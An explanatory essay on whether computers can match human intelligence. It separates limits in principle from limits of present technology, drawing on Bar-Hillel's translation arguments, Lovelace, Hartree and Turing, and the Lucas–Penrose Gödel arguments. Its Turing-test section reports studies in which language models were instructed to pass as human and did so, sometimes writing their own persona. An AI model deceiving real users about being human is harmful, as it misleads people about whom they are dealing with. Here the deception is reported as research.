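# Whether computers can match human intelligence, and whether the limits claimed for them are permanent or belong only to present technology

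## What it means to say that computers cannot match human intelligence

People have argued since the 1840s over whether a computing machine could match human intelligence. In this debate, human-level intelligence is the ability to perform the range of human mental tasks about as well as people do, though authors disagree about whether it must also include physical tasks or understanding. A single machine system with that ability across the whole range is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of those who deny that computers will match human intelligence have meant that they never will, others have meant that they will not with the machines or methods of their day, and a few have made both claims within ten pages of the same text.

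The word "cannot" can express at least four claims. The strongest, a *limit in principle*, is that no computer program of any kind could ever match human intelligence. A single program that did so would refute this, however slow or expensive it was. So would a mathematical proof that such a program exists, even if nobody could write it down. A *limit in practice* means that the program may exist in the abstract, but people could never find it, train it or afford it. Refuting this second claim would take a working system at an affordable price, not just a proof that the program exists.

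A *limit of present methods* means that systems built with today's techniques will fall short however large they are made. Success with an enlarged version of the same technique would refute this claim, but success with a new technique would not. This leaves some room for evasion, since people can argue for a long time over whether a much-modified technique is still the old one. The weakest claim is a *shortfall of present systems*, which means only that the systems that exist today do not do the task in question. Testing those systems settles the claim, and next year's systems may succeed without showing that it was wrong when it was made.

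Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. If no program could ever do a thing, then no program that is practical to run could do it, no program of today's kind could, and no program does today. An existing system that succeeds therefore refutes all four claims, while a failure shows only that the system falls short today.

### Turing machines and the words "no program"

The phrase "no program of any kind" is broader than it may seem. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described what is now called a Turing machine, an abstract machine with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. In the same year the American logician Alonzo Church defined computation differently, and Turing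 proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions (pairings of inputs with outputs). *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that later definitions also proved equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture everything anyone could compute by following a fixed step-by-step method. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because mathematics cannot prove that an everyday notion like "step-by-step method" is equivalent to a formal definition.

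All ordinary digital computers can compute the same functions, given enough memory and time. This is as true of a machine from 1950 as of a data centre from 2026, although the data centre is enormously faster. So if computers are limited in principle, better hardware will not remove the limit. A premise about speed, memory or cost also cannot by itself support a limit in principle, because the Turing machine is an abstract model with no restrictions on any of them.

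The thesis concerns which functions a machine can compute, not the method it uses. Campero and colleagues point out that two programs can sort the same list by quite different procedures. The thesis also does not imply that the human mind works like a Turing machine, or that a Turing machine could reproduce everything a mind does. That is a further claim, which people who assert a limit in principle usually deny. It is reasonable to look for such limits, since Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can solve certain well-defined problems. It is still an open question whether people can do anything that no machine can.

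### Bar-Hillel's box and pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, made arguments of all four strengths about a single mental task, translation. He began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, and later reckoned that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who gave it more than half his time. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. Many of them hoped for fully automatic high-quality translation, in which a machine translates a text as well as a person would, with no human editor.

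Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, set out to show that computers could not produce high-quality translations without human help. His example is a short story about a small boy, John, who is delighted to find his lost toy box. It includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

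Bar-Hillel's reason is that the words alone do not settle the meaning. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, fountain pens and playpens are, so they know that a toy box will not fit in a fountain pen. The American science administrator Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge with them, and that a machine would do no better by scanning the whole paragraph or even a whole book.

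Bar-Hillel's colleagues proposed the obvious solution of giving the machine the knowledge. He wrote that this would mean supplying it with a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite in number. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Macklovitch (1995) made the same point about the pen example, arguing that a machine needs not only facts about sizes but also the ability to reason about what follows when one object is inside another.

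Bar-Hillel's argument was surely right about the systems of 1960, since none of their dictionaries or programs held any information about the sizes of things. It is also a good argument about the methods of 1960, because a program made of a dictionary and rules of grammar does not acquire the missing fact by scanning more of the same story. His remarks about the encyclopedia go further and amount to a limit in practice, because nobody could write down all that a reader knows. He also warned that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

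Bar-Hillel's claim of a limit in principle is false if taken literally, because anyone can write a program that renders "pen" as "playpen" whenever "toy box" appears nearby. He saw this and reasonably excluded such "ad hoc" procedures, on the ground that they break down at the next example. His argument then depends entirely on the step about inference, and there he conceded that one could envisage a machine that drew the same inferences as a person. He objected that "there exists so far no serious proposal" for making it draw them when a person would. But the lack of a proposal in 1960 does not establish that no "imaginable" program could do this without some further reason why no proposal will ever come, and he did not give one.

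### What a time-bound qualifier does

Phrases such as "so far", "not yet" and "at the present level of development" are time-bound qualifiers, which restrict a claimed limit to the technology of a particular date. A reader who misses them can mistake a claim about present technology for a claim about a permanent limit. Bar-Hillel's writings are a good example, because his claim got stronger over the years while his reasons stayed much the same.

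Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, held that no method of removing ambiguities of meaning was feasible "for the time being". That phrase limits his claim to 1951 and leaves open what computers might do later. He suggested that it might help to know how often every pair and triple of words occurs in a language, which no linguist knew, or to have a "learning" organ, which was still rudimentary. Two years later, in *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) stated more definitely that highly accurate, fully automatic translation was out of the question in the near future. He held that it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two.

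*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) is inconsistent about whether the limit on machine translation is permanent. The main survey declares fully automatic, high-quality translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Some pages later, it restricts the claim to machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word", which Bar-Hillel did not believe would ever translate consistently well. The demonstration in the appendix opens with a forecast, calling the goal a dream that will not come true in the foreseeable future. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) treats the limit as permanent. It states that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts, and that speculation about learning machines was at best premature.

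The qualified versions are much harder to refute, since no system built in 2025 can disprove a claim about what was feasible in 1951. But a qualifier on its own makes a claim safer by making it vague, because "not yet" is compatible with success next year and with no success ever. The optimists had the same problem. Victor Yngve, who took over the MIT group, wrote that machines would "eventually" translate without human help, and Bar-Hillel rightly complained that no one could tell how far off "eventually" was.

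The 1953 version of the claim is the most informative because it names what would have to change before computers could translate well, namely storage and learning. People could check for progress in both, and a computer that translated well without either would have proved the claim wrong. Both have since changed. A few trillion bits is a few hundred gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and learning has replaced the hand-written dictionary.

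### How present systems translate

Bar-Hillel dismissed the encyclopedia because he pictured people compiling it. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) concedes that he was right that supplying facts by hand, such as the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens, would take an impractical amount of knowledge. It proposes instead to let a program learn from large collections of ordinary text. Present systems do this on a very large scale.

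Neural networks are programs made of layers of weighted sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times with other examples. A large language model is a neural network that has learned in this way to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools. A network can predict text about children and toy boxes more easily if its weights reflect what fits into what, so training can leave some of this knowledge in the weights without an engineer typing it in. In a way this combines the two routes that Bar-Hillel mentioned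 in 1951, the statistics of word sequences and the learning organ.

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For translation, the Conference on Machine Translation organises a comparison every year. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems, including 36 submitted by competitors, most of whom used large language models. The organisers chose recent texts because these were less likely to be in the systems' training data, and where they had enough material they chose the passages that looked hardest to translate. Professional annotators judged the output. The human translation was in the winning group for six of 15 language pairs, and in the other nine at least one machine did better than the human translator. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro,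 a general-purpose language model from Google, which seems to fit Bar-Hillel's 1953 claim that a translation machine would need to resemble a human being in versatility.

His standard in 1960 was the average qualified translator, mistakes included. By that standard, the annotators' verdict refutes "altogether" and "will never approach", at least for some languages and some kinds of text. How firmly it does so depends on how far one trusts the annotators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes human judgement of translations as the gold standard but also as unreliable, because evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. Automatic scoring is worse. The system that came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair did considerably less well when Kocmi and colleagues had people judge it.

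Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best translation systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in particular language pairs. Machine translation is far weaker for many other languages. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, human raters scored translations in 57 directions. The average rose from 2.67 for the baseline systems to 3.38 for the new ones, on a scale where 4 is "really good" and 5 is "perfect". Bar-Hillel's claim of impossibility has held up less well than his 1960 warning that a smooth, grammatical translation with occasional errors is dangerous because it gives the reader few cues that anything is wrong.

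The pen sentence is no longer much of a test, because it has been in print for over sixty years and a system that learns from published text may have seen the answer. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed a better kind of test, using pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. A translator into French has to decide which noun is meant, because the two nouns differ in gender and the pronoun must agree. Davis chose examples in which knowing which words tend to appear together should not help, which is the situation Bar-Hillel had in mind.

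### One success against many failures

A claim that no program will ever do something is a claim about every program that anyone could write, so a single counterexample disproves it, but even many failures do not prove it. The translation programs that existed by 1960, for example, were hardly a fair sample of all possible programs. There were a few dozen at most, and the people who wrote them shared the same machines and mostly the same ideas.

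Campero and colleagues describe this ambiguity in a related debate, about whether digital computers could be conscious. Critics often argue that current algorithms lack something essential. The same failures can be taken as evidence that every digital approach will have similar limitations, or as a pointer to a different digital approach that will work. To avoid such confusions, they sort objections by force, separating arguments that digital consciousness is strictly impossible from arguments that it faces serious practical difficulties.

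Failure is still some evidence of a limit in practice. If many quite different methods fail at the same point and for the same reason, it becomes more plausible that people will not find a way around the problem, though how much more is a matter of judgement. But a record of failures is not enough to show that computers can never succeed. That requires an argument from what computers are, like the one Turing gave in 1936 for his unsolvable problems. The dispute is then about whether the argument's premises are true of people and machines.

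The rule about one success also has a weakness, because it depends on people agreeing that there was a success. With translation, they can at least compare the two versions side by side, but there is much less agreement on what counts as matching human intelligence as a whole.

It helps to read each argument for a limit slowly and ask the same questions of each. What exactly does the author claim that computers cannot do? Does the claim cover all programs, only those that people could find and have the resources to use, only the methods of the time, or only the systems that then existed? Which premise does the limit depend on, and would the argument hold without it? Does that premise refer to the technology of the day, openly or in a phrase like "so far", and if so, does the author name what would have to change? What has happened since the argument was made?

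## Lovelace, Hartree and Turing on whether the limit lies in computers or in the computers built so far

One of the oldest claims about what computers cannot do dates from 1843 and concerns the Analytical Engine, which nobody ever finished building. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed it as a general-purpose computer made of wheels and cards. The University of Oklahoma describes it as a programmable machine that would take its input from punched cards. It could repeat a series of operations or choose the next one according to an earlier result.

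Babbage lectured on the Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and the military engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French two years later. Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* calls these notes the most comprehensive description of the Engine's more advanced capabilities. Menabrea's article, translated as *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, opens by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that requires reasoning.

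In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The fuller passage, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, adds that the Engine cannot anticipate mathematical truths and that its purpose is to help people use what they already know. But she also expected that arranging formulae to suit the machine would give new insight into the mathematics.

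Lovelace's remark is about one machine, and she gave no argument about others. She also didn't qualify it with a word like "yet", so a reader can take it as a description of Babbage's design or as a claim about all computers.

### Hartree's qualification

The physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree brought the remark into the modern debate. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts that he wrote to *The Times* in November 1946 to object to the term "electronic brain", arguing that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". He returned to the subject in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, in a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Ada Lovelace*. He complained that the term suggests a machine that thinks for itself, when "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by its designer and operator. By then he had found that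 Lovelace had made the point a century earlier, and he quoted her.

Hartree then qualified Lovelace's remark, in a passage that Turing (1950) reproduces in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The remark, Hartree wrote, does not imply that nobody could build electronic equipment that will "think for itself". Engineers might, for example, give a machine something like a conditioned reflex, a response that an animal acquires through repeated experience, and this could serve as a basis for learning. Hartree called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether this was possible in principle. He concluded only that "the machines constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this property.

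This is an early example of a claim limited to the computers of its time, and an unusually good one because Hartree named what would have to change, which was their ability to learn. Bar-Hillel named the same thing for translation four years later. Hartree's qualification is easy to miss because the complaint about "electronic brains" sounds so final. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, describes Hartree as using Lovelace's notes to play down the human-like abilities that Turing expected of computers. He did, but he left open whether computers could have those abilities in principle.

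Turing said that he agreed thoroughly with Hartree, and added that if some later digital computer does think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program, because the Engine was a universal machine. In a sense, then, the Engine may have had the ability to think for itself all along, although neither Lovelace nor Babbage had any reason to claim it. If this is right, "not with the machines of the time" can refer only to a lack of storage, speed or programs, because later digital computers have no other advantage over Babbage's design.

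### The imitation game

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man. People now call the game the Turing test and usually play it with a machine and a person who both claim to be human.

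Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in the imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) accordingly treats the game as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers rather than a practical benchmark. In 1960, Bar-Hillel denied that any imaginable computer would do well at translation.

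### Turing's replies

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he spent most of the paper on objections. One objection drew on Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements that a logical system can neither prove nor disprove. Turing replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of similar limitations. His replies about induction, storage, surprise and learning matter most to the question of whether the limits lie in all computers or only in those built so far.

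Many people accepted that machines could do some things but insisted that no machine would ever, for example, have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience or do something really new. Turing observed that they usually gave no reasons. He suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

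This is a good reply, because thousands of looms and steam engines are poor evidence about universal computers when none of them was universal. Even the looms that could take new patterns on punched cards could only weave. But the reply only removes one reason for believing in a limit. It does not show that a machine can fall in love, and it does not answer objections based on something other than experience.

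According to Turing, the criticism that a machine cannot behave in very diverse ways "is just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity". He measured capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. The Manchester computer of 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000, or about 2^165,000 possible states. A machine with no outside input and no random element starts to repeat itself as soon as it returns to an earlier state. The number of states therefore limits how varied its behaviour can be, and each extra binary digit of storage doubles that limit.

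However, a large store does not guarantee varied behaviour. Turing himself mentions a machine that only types "0 = 1" repeatedly, and such a machine could have any amount of storage. So his "just a way of saying" is too strong. Small stores explain why early machines could not do much, but a larger store helps only if someone finds a program that uses it. Turing seems to have accepted this, since he later calls the problem "mainly one of programming".

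Turing answered the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise by writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he often worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. This is a rather weak reply to Lovelace, because a surprise caused by the programmer's carelessness is not evidence of originality, and dice surprise people too. Turing foresaw that critics would credit the surprise to the person who noticed it, and answered that noticing a surprise requires the same mental act whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine.

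Turing's better point is that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. The rules of a program fix what it will do, but its author may not know what that is until the machine has run. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for new numbers from its earlier output. People can therefore learn something new when a machine works out the consequences of its rules. Whether this counts as originating something probably depends on whether the result is worth having as well as unexpected.

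Turing's reply about learning has held up best. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce the roughly one billion digits needed to play the imitation game. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it instead of programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be short. The experimenter would try one such machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process would resemble evolution, except that the experimenter could use foresight in choosing the changes.

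Part of the teaching would use rewards to make behaviour more likely and punishments to make it less likely. Because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much a pupil can learn from them, Turing also wanted a language for giving instructions. He had taught one child-machine a few things with this method, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. This describes present neural networks well, since engineers write the training procedure but do not choose the individual weights. The teacher's ignorance also weakens the usual reading of Lovelace, that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do, and Turing noticed that her sentence does not contain the word "only".

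Lovelace's objection can be modified to say that a learned result still originates in data that people supplied. Turing wrote that no one can be certain their own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. If an origin in earlier input rules out originality, it rules out human originality too. The modified objection also does not apply to every learning program. When a program learns a board game by playing against itself, people give it only the rules and the learning procedure, and it has no human games to copy.

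This answer does not rebut a narrower version of the charge, which is that people also learn from others but go further beyond what they were taught than machines do. That may well be true of a particular system. But the difference is one of degree, which experiments can test, and it gives no reason to think that a different learning program could not go as far as people do. The narrower charge is a reasonable claim about present methods, but it needs another premise to establish a limit in principle.

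### The prediction for about 2000

Turing also believed that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures are a prediction, not the standard for winning the game. The machine wins if interrogators are wrong as often with it as they were with the man.

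No program is known to have met Turing's prediction by 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool judges, offered a grand prize for a program that passed robustly. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that nobody won it before the contest ended in 2020. In a mass online game that Jannai and colleagues described in 2023, players talked for two minutes to either a person or a language model. When they talked to a model, they identified it correctly only 60 percent of the time. That is below Turing's 70 percent, but the players had less than half the time he allowed and no human player to compare the machine with.

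### Jones and Bergen's test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with all three players. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a "persona" prompt, which described an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

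The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

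With the persona, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 27 percent of games, far below Turing's 70 percent and worse than chance. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. Even with the extra time, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent.

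Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late, and his estimate of the storage needed was too low, at least for large language models. He estimated a billion binary digits, which is 125 megabytes. The 405 billion weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 6,500 times as much at the usual 16 bits each. A much smaller program might also pass, since nobody has established the minimum size.

The result is much less informative about intelligence, although people have cited it as evidence that machines have reached the human level. GPT-4o can write programs and answer exam questions and ELIZA can't, but interrogators chose the two as the human about equally often, so the test is not measuring general ability. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, whereas Turing had imagined questions about chess,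 arithmetic and sonnets. Interrogators who chose a witness because it did not know something tended to be right, so ignorance now helps a player seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

The outcome also depends on the interrogator. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes an interpretation in which the test reveals more about the interrogator's limitations than about the machine's intelligence. This is a particular problem for Turing's 70 percent mark, because the online workers identified even ELIZA correctly only 73 percent of the time.

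The persona prompt raises Lovelace's objection again, because people worked out how a model could seem human and then told it what to do. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that further training could produce the same behaviour without a prompt. They concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this more directly. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as their human participants and had it write its own prompt, adding only a limit on the length of its answers. The game was in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the true accuracy could still be about two-thirds, so this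 is weaker evidence of a pass than the American result. But it suggests that the model doesn't need a persona written by researchers. The judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

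## Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

In 1950 Turing briefly answered the objection that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas was not satisfied with his answer, and in 1961 he turned the objection into the best-known argument for a limit in principle. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave it a new form in 1994. Both men started from a mathematical theorem that applies to every program, rather than generalising from the machines of their day, but they also needed a premise about people.

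### What the theorem states

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. It must be possible to check mechanically whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that no consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic is complete.

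The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the theorem precisely. Let F be a formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, which has seven simple axioms about counting, addition and multiplication. From a description of F, one can mechanically construct a sentence G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. F cannot disprove G either if it also never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is no such number. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove as long as F is consistent.

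To construct G, Gödel first gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers. Because checking a proof is mechanical, F has a formula for "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y". This formula is used to define Prov(y), which means "F has a proof of the formula with code y".

The sentence also has to refer to itself. The trick, which Raatikainen (2025), in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, sets out formally, is to put a formula's own code number into the formula. Let B(x) be the formula "F has no proof of the sentence that results from putting x into the formula with code x". B(x) has a code number of its own, say k. Putting k into B gives the sentence B(k), which is about the result of putting k into the formula with code k. That result is B(k) itself. Call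 this sentence G. F can prove that

G ↔ not Prov(code of G),

which means that G is true exactly when F has no proof of it.

Suppose F proved G. That proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove Prov(code of G). By the equivalence, F would then prove that G is false, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

The "if" in that sentence is easy to overlook. G can still be proved in other systems, since a system with G as an extra axiom proves it in one line. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but F can prove "if F is consistent, then G".

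### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows.

1. A machine works by a definite set of rules, so the statements that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that is a complete model of the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence that such a machine cannot produce as true.
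4. A person standing outside the system can see that this sentence is true.
5. So whatever machine anyone proposes, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas stated that this is a limit in principle. He accepted that engineers could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of human thinking, and that machines would do many things better than people. He denied only that a single machine could do everything a mind can. He pointed out that these positions are consistent, just as every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all the others.

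Adding the missing sentence to the machine only produces a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. A machine programmed to keep adding Gödel sentences for ever would still be following a finite rule, and the enlarged system would still be incomplete. Turing had objected that a person who defeats one machine has not defeated all machines at once. Lucas replied that he doesn't need to defeat them all at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which the other side must first name the machine that is supposed to equal the mind, and he then looks for a sentence that the machine cannot prove. This seems right, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine.

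Lucas also considered machines that go beyond deduction. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the machine chooses its new axioms by rules, those rules belong to a larger formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence. If it chooses at random, he argued, it does not convincingly imitate intelligence. His argument therefore also applies to learning programs, if they are consistent.

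### How would anyone know that the machine is consistent?

Logicians and philosophers widely agree that the argument fails, usually because of the fourth premise. The standard objection goes back to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. A person can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. The person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if they can tell that the machine is consistent.

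People often have good reasons to believe that a simple system is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of the standard axioms of arithmetic, using a principle that those axioms cannot prove. But a machine equal to a human mind would be vastly more complicated, and experts have misjudged much simpler systems. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorem would not apply to Church's own system. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that it was inconsistent.

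Paul Benacerraf raised a related problem in 1967. To write down a machine's Gödel sentence, a person has to understand the machine's program, and the program of a human mind might be too complex for any human to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports Lucas's reply that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help. Such help might make it possible to write the sentence, but it would not establish that the system is consistent, so Putnam's objection would remain.

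Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people may be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, and the theorem puts no limit on it. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", and that people withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

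People do generally remove contradictions when they notice them, but they may still hold others they haven't noticed, and a program could have the same habit. Lucas considered a machine with a rule for suppressing its contradictions and called it arbitrary and irrational. Perhaps it would be, but that doesn't show that people are any different.

Lucas also argued that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system. He held that a mind can argue informally for its own consistency, and must assume it to think at all. But a mind that has to assume it is consistent may still be inconsistent. A machine could also adopt its own consistency as an unproved working assumption and derive its Gödel sentence from that, which would put it in much the same position as a person who trusts their own reasoning.

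People may also have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence seems to be true. Other people can assert it consistently, but this does not make them more intelligent than Lucas, and it is doubtful that a machine's inability to assert one sentence about itself means much more.

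Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable, or both. He was inclined to reject the second possibility, but that conviction about mathematics does not follow from his theorem. To get from Gödel's conclusion to Lucas's, one would need a separate argument that people could in principle solve every such problem.

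### Penrose's versions of 1989 and 1994

Penrose's first version of the argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), is close to Lucas's. It uses Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that never proves anything false. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, conceded that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but thought Gödel's gave him something more.

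This claim is more careful than saying that mathematicians use no procedure at all. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of his second book, noted that none of them disputed it. They had little need to, since mathematicians could still be using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody could recognise as sound. Penrose thought the second possibility far-fetched, because mathematicians do not accept rules they cannot understand and insist on reducing a proof to obvious steps. But a program too complex for anyone to understand could still produce proofs in which every step is obvious.

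In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to close these gaps with a new argument, which he restated in 1996. The argument starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove.

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains all the methods of proof that are in principle available to people. Penrose abbreviates this as "I am F".
2. If I am F, then F is sound, because methods of proof are methods that people rightly trust.
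3. Let F′ be F together with the extra statement "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too.
4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, which is exactly the kind of thing that F′ should be able to prove.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The advantage of this version is that nobody has to check whether F is consistent, because its soundness is supposed to follow from the assumption that F is us. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this version much more interesting than the first and regretted that most commentators had missed it. He located the weakness in the second step, where people are supposed to know that they are sound. He and Daryl McCullough argued that this supposed knowledge leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer.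 If so, the contradiction in the last step gives no reason to reject the idea that the mind is a computer.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if one considers only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this form and no false ones. Such a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, so self-trust is not always paradoxical. But the imaginary reasoner is not a computer, and the example gives no reason to think that people are entitled to the same trust in themselves. A computer reasoner can avoid the contradiction by not claiming to know that it is sound.

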